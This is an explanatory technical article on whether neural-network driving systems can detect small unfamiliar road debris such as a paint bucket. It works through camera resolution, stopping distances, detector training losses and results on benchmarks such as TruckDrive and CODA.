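# Can a neural-network driving system recognise a paint bucket on the road as an obstacle?

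## What it means for a car to recognise an obstacle

Self-driving cars, and cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a person's supervision, run software called the driving stack, which turns sensor data into steering and braking. Much of this software now consists of neural networks. Engineers build these programs by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until the outputs match a set of examples, instead of writing each rule themselves. To train a network to find objects in camera images, people mark the cars, pedestrians and bicycles in many thousands of pictures, and the training process tunes the network to reproduce the marks.

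Roads also hold objects that nobody has marked, such as a ladder that slid off a truck, pieces of a tyre or a tin of paint that rolled out of a pickup. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), estimates that between 2018 and 2023 debris played a part in 53,287 police-reported crashes a year in the United States, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths (range 55 to 89). No national database records debris separately, so the researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan, worked out how often crashes that looked debris-related really were, and scaled the national counts by those shares. The Foundation warns against comparing the result with its own estimate for 2011–2014 to find a trend, because that estimate used a different method.

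In about 11% of these crashes, a vehicle avoided an object and then hit something else, yet these crashes account for 49% of the deaths. This suggests that a car that swerved hard around all road debris would create a new danger. The figures don't measure how often swerving works, because successful swerves don't appear in police reports.

### A bucket in the lane

The running example here is a five-gallon paint bucket, about 37 cm high and 30 cm across, though models differ slightly. The *5 Gallon Clear Plastic Pail* from Uline, an American packaging supplier, is 36.8 cm high and 30.8 cm across at its widest, and weighs 0.68 kg empty. Uline's *5 Gallon Economy Plastic Pail* is about a centimetre shorter. A smaller example is Uline's *1 Gallon Metal Paint Can*, which is 19.4 cm high and 16.7 cm across.

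Neither the bucket nor the can fits under an ordinary car. Tesla's *Compare Model 3* page gives a ground clearance of 138 mm, and Kelley Blue Book's *2026 Toyota Camry Specs, Features & Options* lists 5.4 inches, or 13.7 cm. Upright, the bucket is about 23 cm too tall and the can between 5 and 6 cm. Both are still too tall on their sides, the can by about 3 cm. How much damage a collision does depends on the contents. A full five-gallon (19-litre) bucket of paint weighs more than 20 kg, about thirty times as much as an empty one, but the two look the same if the bucket is opaque and has its lid on.

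### From the camera to the brakes

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical driving stack as a chain of modules. The camera delivers a stream of images, and localisation software works out where the car is relative to a map. Perception software uses the images to detect and classify objects, mark the drivable area, and estimate where things are and how fast they move. Tracking, usually a part of perception, links detections from successive images, so that a box around the bucket in one frame and a slightly larger box in the next count as one object that the car is approaching. Many trackers also drop a detection that appears only once. Prediction software forecasts how other road users will move over the next few seconds, and normally forecasts that a bucket will stay put. The planner then computes a trajectory, which sets the car's path and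 speed, and a control layer converts it into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

The handoff from perception to the planner matters most for the bucket. In a modular stack, the planner works from perception's output rather than the image itself, so a bucket missing from that output cannot change the planned path. The output can include more than a list of named objects. *Perception component design*, from the documentation of the open-source driving stack Autoware, describes perception sending the planner recognised objects, an "obstacle segmentation" (the sensor points that belong to things in the way) and a grid map of the space around the car.

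An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network trained to turn camera images into a driving path or controls, without having to list objects in between. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) explains that some of these models have no perception step, while others learn, as side tasks, to detect objects or predict which space is occupied.

### Four events behind one word

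To say that a car "recognises" a bucket can mean any of four things: the bucket leaves a trace in the image, the system detects that something is there, the system labels it, or the car brakes or steers in response. In a textbook case all four happen in that order, which is probably why one word covers them all, but some can easily happen without the others.

A bucket leaves a trace in a driving system when light from it changes some pixels in the camera image, but the system can have this trace without reporting an obstacle. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) tested several ways of finding small objects on the road with a stereo camera (two cameras side by side, whose slightly different views give distance). In one scene, a square timber lay in plain view on the road and left a trace, but none of the methods reported it because it was too low.

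A system can also detect an obstacle without naming it, and the same study contains many such detections. Its method checks small patches of the image pair and decides whether each fits a road-like surface or something that rises from it. The output is "obstacle" or "free space", and the software doesn't need to determine whether the obstacle is a pallet or a football. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, allows something similar. In Autoware's *reference implementation*, the default filter removes the laser points that come from the ground, leaving those from things the car must avoid, such as construction cones. A separate component recognises objects. Neural networks don't have to name what they find either. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* presents one that groups laser points into individual objects whether or not it has a class for them.

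A network can also give an obstacle the wrong name. Many driving networks perform semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel of the image to a class on a fixed list, so a bucket's pixels get a label even if no class on the list fits. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that such networks often label unfamiliar objects wrongly with high confidence. How much the error matters depends on the label. If the network labels the bucket "traffic cone", the car still has good reason to drive around it. If the label is "road", the segmentation no longer shows an obstacle there. Counting both simply as misclassifications hides this difference in safety.

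A car can also respond to an obstacle without naming it, since a planner can stop for an unlabelled cluster of points. It may even respond without detecting the obstacle, as when the car ahead brakes for the bucket and the car behind slows to keep its distance, with the bucket still out of view. On video this looks like excellent obstacle recognition. Conversely, a system can detect and correctly name a drifting plastic bag and not react, which is usually the right response. So a car's behaviour in a single clip is weak evidence of what it detected. A dashboard display that shows no bucket is weak evidence too, because the system may have detected an unlabelled object that the display has no picture for.

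### Obstacle, class and anomaly

From here on, *obstacle* means anything on the road that the car should not drive into or over. A *class* is a category, such as car or pedestrian, that engineers train a network to output. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark for methods that find unfamiliar objects in road scenes, defines an *anomaly* as an object that fits none of the classes in the training data. A car in a colour that never appeared in training is not an anomaly, because it is still a car.

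Chan and colleagues built two separate tests. The first, for anomalies, has 100 images with strange things anywhere in the scene, such as animals or unknown vehicles. It treats as normal anything that fits one of 19 classes from Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street images. But it can be unclear whether an object fits a class (a rickshaw may or may not count as a car), and a car needs the road ahead to be clear of any hazard, familiar or not. So they added a second test of 327 images, in which the task is to mark whatever is in the way on the road, regardless of class. A patch of road that merely looks different from the rest counts as drivable in this test, so a dried splash of paint from the bucket would not be an obstacle.

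Four objects show how far the definitions diverge:

| Object in the lane | Obstacle? | Cityscapes class | Anomaly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sheet of cardboard | No, if it really lies flat | None | Yes |
| Empty plastic bag | No | None | Yes |
| Fallen bicycle | Yes | Bicycle | No |
| Five-gallon bucket | Yes | None | Yes |

Researchers differ on whether a flat sheet of cardboard counts as an obstacle. Pinggera and colleagues treated some very flat objects, lower than 5 cm, as non-hazardous and left them out of their results. Chan and colleagues set no minimum height and label every object that the drivable area visually encloses as an obstacle. Detecting the sheet could therefore count as correct in Chan's test but be left out of Pinggera's results. The sheet is not an obstacle under the definition used here, though it may be hard to distinguish from a low box in a camera image.

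The bag is harder to judge, because it is harmless when it is light and soft, and an image shows neither property directly. An empty bag can billow up to the height of the bucket. A full garbage bag can be heavy, and *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), a new collection of camera and lidar recordings, includes garbage bags among its unknown obstacles, along with cardboard boxes, plastic boxes and small trash bins. A driving system that treats all bags alike will sometimes brake unnecessarily if it avoids them, or hit a heavy one if it ignores them.

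A bicycle in the road is an obstacle, but it is on the class list, so a system built only to find anomalies would be right to ignore it. Pinggera and colleagues had counted bicycles, and even children, as anomalies in their images, and Chan and colleagues filtered these out because both occur in the Cityscapes training data. Being on the list does not guarantee detection, because a bicycle lying on its side may look quite unlike the upright ones the network learned from.

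Other researchers define these terms differently, which makes it easy to misread a result. Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" only for rare instances within a known category, such as an odd type of vehicle, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for objects from categories absent from training. By these definitions the bucket is an OOD object, and the fallen bicycle might be an anomaly. Yan and colleagues define an anomaly as an unknown physical obstacle that poses a collision or navigation risk. To apply this definition consistently, they label by location. An object outside their 19 classes counts as an anomaly if it is on the drivable surface or immediately next to it. A bin on the far side of the pavement goes into a separate category, which they don't score.

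That rule addresses a criticism in Zheng (2025), *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, that existing anomaly detectors mark things that have no bearing on driving. The bucket stops being an anomaly once someone adds "bucket" to the detector's list of classes. Whether it is an obstacle depends on where it lies and on the car's ground clearance, and this is the only one of the two judgements the car has to get right.

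### The sceptical argument

The doubt about camera-only cars turns up in online forums with a plastic bucket as the example. If the network never had data on buckets, the thought goes, the car will take the bucket for part of the road, whereas radar or lidar would register something solid without identifying it. A forum post is no evidence about how any car works, but the reasoning behind it deserves a careful statement:

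1. An object detector reports only the classes on which engineers trained it.
2. A paint bucket is not among those classes.
3. Nothing else in the driving stack reports the bucket.
4. The car does not avoid what no part of the stack reports.

Therefore the car does not avoid the bucket.

The claim about detectors is ambiguous. It may mean that a detector labels everything it reports with a class it was trained on. That is true by definition of a closed-set detector, a network that can report only objects from a fixed list of classes. The claim may also mean that a detector reports something only when a real member of one of those classes is present. The argument depends on this second, stronger reading, which would be false if a detector reported a bucket as a traffic cone or had an output for "some object, kind unknown".

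The premise that a network has no class for buckets is false for any network whose label list includes "bucket". It is also false for a network with a broad class such as "debris", if the training examples taught the network to put buckets there.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that nothing else reports the bucket. That premise is doubtful as a general claim about what is possible, because stereo cameras and lidar can both detect an object without identifying its kind. It may still hold for a particular car. Autoware's ground filter, for example, works on laser points, so it can't help a car without lidar. Refuting the premise for a car that drives by camera would require a component that uses camera images to detect kinds of objects it wasn't trained on, far enough ahead for the car to respond. The component would also have to produce few false positives (reports of an obstacle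 where there is none), or engineers would have to set the planner to ignore it.

The last premise holds for a modular stack, apart from lucky cases such as the braking car ahead. It is less certain for end-to-end models. A model with no object list might steer around the bucket because its training included human drivers steering around all sorts of things. If no component reported the bucket, the car would be a counterexample, but one would have to look inside the model to be sure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and notes that many systems under that name keep much of their internal structure. That structure may include something close to a report.

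Refuting any one of the premises defeats the argument but does not show that the car will stop. A driving system can correctly detect the bucket from a good distance and still drive into it if the planner gives the detection too little weight.

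## How much of a small object the camera sees, and how soon

The ability to detect unfamiliar objects helps a car only if the bucket looks large enough in the camera image while the car still has room to stop. Simple formulas give the distance the car needs to stop and the bucket's size in the image at that distance. Both depend heavily on speed.

### Pixels and braking distance

The simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, assumes that light travels in straight lines through a single point. The height of an object in the image is then

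$$h = \frac{f \cdot H}{Z}$$

where *H* is the object's real height, *Z* its distance and *f* the focal length of the camera, expressed in pixels. A longer focal length magnifies the scene and narrows the view. Pinggera and colleagues used a focal length of 2,300 pixels and images of 2048 × 1024 pixels, or about two megapixels. In such an image, the five-gallon bucket at 100 m is about 8.5 pixels high and 7 wide, and the one-gallon can is about 4.5 pixels high. The bucket covers some 60 of the image's 2.1 million pixels.

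The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the deceleration. Assume a delay of half a second, which has to cover taking the image, processing it and building up brake pressure, and a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. A car at 50 km/h then travels 7 m during the delay and 16 m while braking, 23 m in all. At 108 km/h (30 m/s) the two parts are 15 m and 75 m, which makes 90 m.

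Putting the two formulas together gives the size of each object at the last moment when braking still prevents a collision:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Bucket | Can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 37 pixels high | 19 pixels high |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 16 | 8.5 |
| 108 km/h | 90 m | 9.4 | 5 |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 6.7 | 3.5 |

Real systems often have to detect the bucket earlier than this. If the software waits another half second to confirm the detection in several images, a car at 108 km/h has to first see the bucket at 105 m, where it is 8 pixels high. Braking also takes longer on a wet road. American road designers assume a deceleration of only 3.4 m/s², and at that rate the car needs 147 m, a distance at which the bucket is less than 6 pixels high.

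Some methods can detect an obstacle that is only about six pixels high in the image. Pinggera and colleagues detected obstacles 5 cm high at 20 m, which are just under 6 pixels high in their images, with few false positives. Their method relies on stereo disparity, which is about seven times larger at 20 m than at 147 m, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a bucket at 147 m.

### What the network keeps

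Most detection networks turn the image, layer by layer, into coarser grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. The stride is the width of that patch in pixels. Many detectors make their predictions from grids with strides of 8, 16 and 32. At 100 m the bucket is roughly the size of one cell at stride 8, but it covers only about a quarter of a cell's area at stride 16 and about 6% at stride 32.

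An object smaller than a cell can still leave a trace, because the early layers work on finer detail and can pass on a sign that the patch contains something with a sharp edge. But at stride 32 the same cell also encodes the other 960 or so pixels, which show road texture, lane paint and shadows, so the bucket's signal is easily lost.

Engineers can recover some of this detail with a feature pyramid. It feeds wide context from the coarse grids back into the fine ones, so the network can examine a small patch while taking into account that it lies in the middle of a lane. Many systems shrink the image before the network runs to save computing time, and a feature pyramid cannot restore the lost pixels. Keeping the full image avoids this loss, but an image twice as wide and twice as high has four times as many pixels to process.

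Processing a crop takes less computation than processing the whole image at full resolution. If software shrinks an eight-megapixel image threefold in each direction, about 1280 × 720 pixels remain. A crop of the same size from the middle of the original takes no more computation to process and shows a distant bucket three times as tall. With a camera that covers about 53 degrees, this crop takes in roughly 30 m of width at a distance of 100 m. That is more than wide enough for one carriageway of a motorway, but the lane can fall outside the crop on a bend or a hill.

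Combining several frames also helps, since random noise changes from frame to frame while the bucket remains in each one. Waiting for the bucket to appear larger is less useful, because in half a second at 108 km/h the car travels 15 m and the bucket's image grows only from about 8 pixels to about 9.

### How detectors do at motorway distances

*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, tests how well current networks perform at long distances. Distance matters because a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h needs more than 150–200 m to stop. The recordings come from a truck with 37 sensors, driven mainly on highways in eight US states. Each camera image has 3848 × 2168 pixels and covers 52.8 degrees horizontally, which gives a focal length of roughly 4,000 pixels. A bucket at 100 m would therefore be about 15 pixels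 high.

The labels cover objects up to 1,000 m away in the images and up to 400 m away in three dimensions. One of the nine classes, "road obstructions", includes lost cargo and other debris as well as cones and potholes. A detector trained on these recordings may therefore have a class that covers a bucket, contrary to the sceptic's premise.

Ghilotti and colleagues trained four camera detectors on about 140,000 labelled samples and tested them on another 25,000. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false reports.

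| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 63.9% | 54.6% | 43.2% | 15.3% |
| ViTDet | 58.3% | 51.8% | 33.9% | 3.3% |
| DETR | 41.2% | 24.7% | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| YOLO11x | 36.3% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 2.0% |

These scores average over all nine classes, and most of the objects are much bigger than a bucket. A car about 1.5 m high is four times as tall as the bucket, so a bucket at 60 m looks about as tall as a car at 250 m. By this conversion, to stop for the bucket from 50 km/h, a system must detect it when it looks as tall as a car at a little over 90 m, which the better detectors do fairly well. From 108 km/h, the equivalent car distance is about 370 m, where the best of the four detectors scores only 15%. The comparison is crude, because the classes also include large trucks and small cones, and haze affects a distant car more than a nearby bucket.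 Still, it suggests that the headline ranges of such detectors are far too optimistic for small debris.

Between 150 and 250 m, DINO scored five times as high as YOLO11x on the same scenes. The recordings evidently contained information that YOLO11x didn't use, so the camera alone can't explain a low score at long range.

Locating an object in three dimensions is harder still. Far3D, which uses only cameras, scored 35.5% within 50 m, 11.1% between 50 and 150 m and 0.3% between 150 and 250 m. TransFusion-L, a lidar method, scored lower within 50 m, at 30.1%, but still scored 22.3% between 150 and 250 m. Ghilotti and colleagues attribute part of the camera networks' weakness to limits on computing power, which forced them to shrink the images threefold. A bucket at 100 m is then only about 5 pixels high, less than in a full-size two-megapixel image, so the expensive camera loses its advantage.

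Ghilotti and colleagues also trained UniAD, an end-to-end model, to plan the truck's path. To fit an area of 250 × 250 m into memory, the model used a grid of 200 × 200 cells, each 1.25 m wide. A bucket would cover about 5% of a cell. The planned positions differed from the recorded ones by 0.57 m at the first step, 3.42 m at the sixth, and 2 m on average. They considered the grid too coarse to count collisions meaningfully.

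This experiment is weak evidence about end-to-end driving by camera, because the researchers had replaced the model's camera component with one that processes lidar, and they compared the model's plans with recordings instead of letting it drive. It does show that a bucket can disappear from a coarse grid whatever the sensor, and the same researchers saw small debris and lost cargo disappear from other coarse grids.

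### Contrast, darkness and weather

The bucket's pixels help the network only if they differ from the pixels around them. On a flat road, the horizon in the image lies at the height of the camera, so anything lower than the camera has road behind it. For a camera mounted 1.4 m up and a bucket 100 m away, the background is the strip of asphalt between 100 m and about 136 m. The network therefore has to distinguish a grey bucket from grey asphalt, whereas an adult's head rises above the horizon and may stand out against the sky. At this distance, nearly half of the bucket's pixels also lie along its outline, where bucket and road blend.

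In *Understanding Crashes Involving Roadway Objects with SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2023) used video of real crashes and near-crashes, recorded by cameras in volunteers' own cars, to measure how contrast affects the distance at which an object can be identified. Of 1,082 events, 95 involved debris or other objects on the road, including one bucket 30 cm high. The researchers found the first image in which they could identify each object and estimated its distance, which averaged about 20 m. Higher contrast was only weakly associated with longer distances. An increase in contrast of ten grey levels corresponded to about 0.8 m more distance, and contrast explained roughly 4% of the variation in distance.

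The 20 m figure is a poor guide to what a current system can do, because the cameras date from the early 2010s, people rather than software identified the objects, and the sample consists of events in which something had already gone wrong.

At night the contrast depends on the headlamps and on how much light the object reflects. A camera can make up for darkness with a longer exposure, which adds blur, or by amplifying the signal, which adds noise. The car's speed causes little of the blur. Driving straight at 108 km/h shifts the image of a bucket 90 m ahead by about a quarter of a pixel during a 20-millisecond exposure. But a bump that pitches the car at 5 degrees per second smears the bucket over 4 pixels, more than a third of its height, during the same exposure.

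Light from a low sun or oncoming headlamps scatters in the windscreen and lens, which brightens dark areas and lowers contrast across the image. Rain leaves drops on the glass, tyres throw up spray, and wet asphalt reflects the lights of other vehicles. A network may handle any of these conditions if its training covered them, but the image will show at most as much of the bucket as it would on a clear day.

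### How far ahead people notice things

Human drivers have trouble with dark objects too. On a closed road in Virginia, 30 people drove at about 40 km/h at night and pressed a button as soon as they could tell that something was ahead. With halogen low beams, they noticed a nearly black strip of truck tyre, 71 by 23 cm, at an average of 73 m, and pedestrians in white clothing at more than 250 m. They would probably notice a white bucket at a distance between these two, since it is small but reflects far more light than the tyre. Ordinary drivers would do worse, because these volunteers knew objects were coming. The aim of the lamps probably also lengthened the distances.

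*Enhanced Night Visibility Series, Volume IV* (Blanco, Hankey and Dingus, 2005) reports companion tests in rain of an infrared imaging system that had helped drivers notice pedestrians and cyclists from farther away in clear conditions. In rain, drivers did no better with it than with low beams alone.

Whether 73 m is enough depends on how fast the driver reacts. Road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds, though the National Academies caution that reaction time is not a fixed human trait and that low contrast and glare slow perception. With that delay and braking at 6 m/s², a person could stop for the tyre from about 65 km/h. A machine that detected the tyre at the same distance and reacted in half a second could stop from about 96 km/h. A camera system can therefore notice an object later than a person does and still stop sooner.

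Drivers can see much more by day. A person with normal vision can resolve details of about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, and a bucket at 100 m spans nearly 13. One pixel of the two-megapixel camera covers about 1.5 arcminutes, so the eye is somewhat sharper than the camera where it is looking directly. Drivers who aren't expecting a bucket will usually notice it later than their eyesight would allow. In the events that Li and colleagues studied, drivers had on average 1.41 seconds to react to animals and debris in daylight. The average was 1.16 seconds when counted from the first video image in which the object could be identified, so these drivers did a little better than the old cameras.

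### The object that road engineers have in mind

Engineers design roads so that a driver can see an obstacle in time to stop, so they have to assume a height for the obstacle. TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, part of the Texas road-design rules, sets the driver's eye height at 3.5 ft (107 cm) and the object's height at 2.0 ft (61 cm), the height of a car's taillight. The bucket is only 60% as tall as that object. Teaching material from the University of Idaho uses an object height of 0.5 ft (15 cm), which is lower than the paint can.

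The object height assumed in road design has changed over time and differs between countries. Koppa, Fambro and Fitzpatrick (2000), in *New Stopping Sight Distance Model for Use in Highway Geometric Design*, trace the basic American model to 1940 and note later changes to its eye and object heights. According to CEDR's *Eusight D2 Literature review*, prepared for European road authorities, some countries base the object height on a car's brake lights and others on an object such as a box. Transoft Solutions, which sells road-design software, lists heights of 20 cm for Australia, 26 cm for Britain, 35 cm for France and 38 cm for Canada, although some of these may be out of date.

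The choice matters most at the top of a hill, where the road hides low objects. On a long, evenly curved crest, the sight distance is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the eye height and the object height. If engineers designed the crest for a 61 cm object, the top of the bucket appears at 90% of the design distance and its base at 57%. At 108 km/h, the usual American assumptions of a 2.5-second reaction time and 3.4 m/s² deceleration give a design distance of 207 m, so the rim appears at about 187 m and the base at about 118 m. Both distances exceed the 90 m that the car needs on a dry road, so a crest built to this standard leaves enough room by day. There may be less room at night. The Federal Highway Administration notes that an object just beyond a crest can stay in shadow until the headlamps shine on it directly.

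### At which speeds the image is the limit

Eight pixels is a reasonable working threshold for detection, though no fixed number separates what a network can detect from what it can't. Eight pixels give the bucket about one full cell at stride 8, and are somewhat more than Pinggera and colleagues needed at short range. By that standard, a two-megapixel image at full resolution shows the bucket in time at speeds up to about 118 km/h on a dry road in daylight, and the can up to about 83 km/h. The limit for the bucket drops to about 90 km/h on a wet road, and to about 87 km/h on a dry road if the software shrinks an eight-megapixel image threefold.

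In town by day, a bucket appears large enough in the image for a camera-driven car to detect it. At 50 km/h it is 37 pixels high when the car has to brake, so a system that misses it there has some other fault, perhaps in its training. On a motorway, image resolution can be the limit, and at 130 km/h it probably is unless the car has a longer lens or processes a full-resolution crop. At night, a dark object may become hard to detect at lower speeds than by day. An object the size of the bucket is still almost 12 pixels high at 73 m, the distance at which the Virginia drivers noticed the tyre, so there can be too little light to detect an object that is large enough in the image.

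## What a detector learns from its training data

A detector's training mostly determines whether it reports a bucket that is large enough in the image. Sceptics argue that a detector reports only the classes it was trained on, and that a paint bucket is not one of them.

### From labelled boxes to a detector

In a detector's training images, each object that belongs to a listed class has a rectangle around it, labelled with the class name. The rest of the image is unmarked. The network produces many candidate boxes for each image. For each box, it outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every class and four numbers that move and resize the box to fit the object.

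Detectors differ in how they produce the candidates. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, uses a region proposal network to find places likely to hold an object of some kind, then classifies them. One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family score every position in the image directly. DETR and its successors output a fixed number of boxes, usually a few hundred.

The training software compares each candidate box with the hand-drawn boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In many detectors, a candidate whose IoU with a labelled car is at least 0.5 becomes an example of "car", and one that matches no labelled box becomes an example of background.

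A loss function turns the errors into one number, and training adjusts the network's settings to reduce it. For a single class, the usual classification loss is

$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the score and *y* is 1 if the candidate is an example of the class and 0 if it isn't. A separate loss measures how badly a box fits. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use

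$$L_{\text{box}} = 2\,L_{\text{GIoU}} + 5\,L_1$$

Here *L*₁ is the sum of the differences between the coordinates of the predicted and the labelled box. *L*<sub>GIoU</sub> is 1 minus the IoU, plus the share of the smallest rectangle around both boxes that neither covers. This last term makes the loss fall as the predicted box approaches the labelled one, even before the two overlap.

On the road, the software discards every candidate box whose best class score is below a confidence threshold. It then removes duplicates, usually by keeping the highest-scoring box in a cluster and deleting the boxes that overlap it heavily. DETR-type detectors can skip this step because their training matches each labelled object to exactly one candidate. A plain closed-set detector has no output for "something else", so if no class score for the bucket passes the threshold, the detector outputs no box for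 it, just as if the road were empty.

### How an unlabelled bucket becomes background

Suppose a bucket stands by the kerb in a training image, and the class list has no place for it. The people who label the image leave it unmarked, so every candidate box on the bucket becomes an example of background, with *y* = 0 for all classes. The network computes the score *p* from an internal value *z*, and the slope of the classification loss is

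$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y = p$$

Training moves *z* against this slope, which lowers the bucket's score for every class. The higher the score was, the more strongly training lowers it. If the network scores the bucket as a little like a traffic cone, training lowers that score in particular. The box loss leaves out the bucket because there is no labelled rectangle to compare the predicted box with, so the network isn't trained to find the bucket's edges.

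A popular variant called focal loss strengthens this effect. It multiplies the loss of a background candidate by a power of its score, usually *p*². Under the ordinary loss, a bucket that the network scores at 0.5 for "cone" counts 69 times as much as a patch of asphalt scored at 0.01. Under focal loss, it counts about 170,000 times as much. Focal loss is meant to keep thousands of easy asphalt patches from outweighing the rare real objects, but much of the correction can also fall on unlabelled things that look like objects.

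A detector learns to treat unlabelled buckets in its training images as background. The strength of this effect depends on how many there are and how often training uses them. Two-stage detectors typically train on a random sample of candidate regions from each image, so they may skip a small bucket. If an object never appears in the training images, the detector doesn't learn to treat it as background, and its score depends on what it resembles. A detector could therefore be more likely to detect a truly novel object than one that appeared unlabelled in a thousand images. Engineers can prevent the effect by marking an area as "ignore", which excludes it from the loss.

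*Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) compared the confidence scores that a standard DETR-type detector gave to boxes on known objects, unknown objects and background. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes. The background scores would have to shift by 0.530 on average to match those of known objects, but by only 0.126 to match those of unknown objects. A threshold high enough to remove the background will therefore remove many unknown objects too.

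The network still held some information about those objects. Zhang and colleagues added a small classifier that used the confidence score, the size and position of the box, and a measure of activity in the network's last hidden layer. It widened the gap between unknown objects and background to 0.538. They trained it on about 400 images in which people had also labelled the unknown objects. The images were not road scenes, so the figures don't apply to driving, but they show that a network can hold usable information about an object even when it gives that object a low class score.

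### Where a bucket falls on the class lists

Public datasets of labelled driving images differ considerably in which object categories they include. The table also includes Objects365, a general dataset that engineers often use to train a detector before training it on driving images.

| Dataset | Classes | Place for a bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, camera images | Vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist | None |
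| SODA10M | Pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram, tricycle | None |
| BDD100K | 10, mostly road users, with traffic lights and signs | None |
| KITTI | 8, including "misc" | Possibly "misc" |
| nuScenes, standard detection task | 10, including traffic cone and barrier | None |
| nuScenes, full labels | 23 | Probably "debris", a kind of "movable object" |
| TruckDrive | 9 | "Road obstructions" |
| Objects365 | 365 | "Barrel/bucket" |

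In the nuScenes dataset, annotators could label a bucket as debris, but the standard detection task leaves that class out. A detector trained for the task therefore treats the bucket as background, even if someone drew a box around it.

Hugging Face's *object365 id2label* listing also includes "Trash bin Can" and "Traffic cone". According to *Objects365*, the collection has more than 600,000 training images and over 10 million hand-labelled boxes. A network that starts with these images trains on labelled buckets, though not necessarily on buckets lying in a lane 60 m away.

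The most common public driving tasks don't include buckets among their classes, but some other lists do. Public datasets can't settle the question for a particular car, because a carmaker can label its own recordings in any way it likes.

### What CODA tested

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of detectors on unusual road objects. It contains 1,500 road scenes with 5,937 such objects in 34 classes. Of the scenes, 1,057 came from ONCE (a Chinese collection of about a million scenes), 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes. An object qualified if it blocked or was about to block a possible path of the car, and if it was either outside the six common classes, taken from SODA10M, or an odd example of one. Over 90% of the objects were "novel", meaning outside those six classes.

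Most of the "novel" objects are traffic cones and barriers, which count as novel only because SODA10M has no class for them. A detector trained on nuScenes would have classes for both.

Software searched the million ONCE scenes by removing ground-level lidar points and grouping the rest into clusters. It projected the clusters into the camera image and dropped those that a segmentation network labelled mostly as road, building, vegetation or other background. A detector then removed the ordinary traffic, which left about a tenth of the scenes. People went through these, corrected the boxes, added objects that the search had missed in the scenes they kept, and ended up with roughly 0.1% of the original collection. Li, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such objects are rare. Because the filters discarded so many scenes, 0.1% is better read as a lower bound.

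Objects like the bucket may well be under-represented. Li, Chen and colleagues removed the ground-level points partly to get rid of "insignificant objects", such as tin cans. A 37 cm bucket is probably tall enough to remain after that step, but the 19 cm paint can may not be. The search also ignored clusters more than 50 m away. If the segmentation network classified a bucket as road, the search deleted it, so the test excludes the mistake that the sceptic has in mind.

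The scenes also differ from the running example in where the objects are. In *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) mapped the objects' positions in the images and found that most of those in the original CODA are at the side of the road, with little relation to the car's path. In a later extension based on SODA10M, more of the objects are near the middle of the image.

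### What the detectors found

Li, Chen and colleagues ran six closed-set detector designs, each trained on SODA10M, BDD100K or Waymo. They scored the detectors by average recall, the share of labelled objects that a predicted box matches, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A match counted even if the predicted class was wrong. The table compares the best closed-set detector for each training set with a region proposal network and ORE, a detector with an explicit "unknown" output.

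| Detector | Training set | Average recall on own test images | On CODA | On CODA, at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 19.6% |
| Proposal network of Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 50.2% | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 16.4% |

The best result, an average recall of 12.8%, can understate how many objects the detector noticed, because average recall demands very tight boxes. If a bucket is 8 pixels high in the image, a box of the right size that sits one pixel too low has an IoU of 0.78 and passes only six of the ten thresholds. A box three pixels too low fails all ten, though either box would be good enough to brake for. In the KITTI part of CODA, Faster R-CNN found 6.7% of medium-sized objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 26.4% at 0.3.

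Even with a generous standard, the detectors missed most of the objects. Size also made a large difference. The BDD100K version of RetinaNet had an average recall of 21.0% for large objects and 4.1% for small ones, those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels. With the two-megapixel camera from the earlier example, the bucket counts as small beyond about 24 m.

Some of the differences between detectors come from the number of boxes they output. The SODA10M version of RetinaNet averaged 86 boxes per image, and Cascade R-CNN, a refinement of Faster R-CNN, averaged 21. When only the ten highest-scoring boxes counted, their recall was nearly equal, at 5.4% and 5.5%. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) notes that a detector can raise its recall of unknown objects simply by proposing more boxes, and therefore limits each detector to 100 per image, which would still be far too many for a planner to act on.

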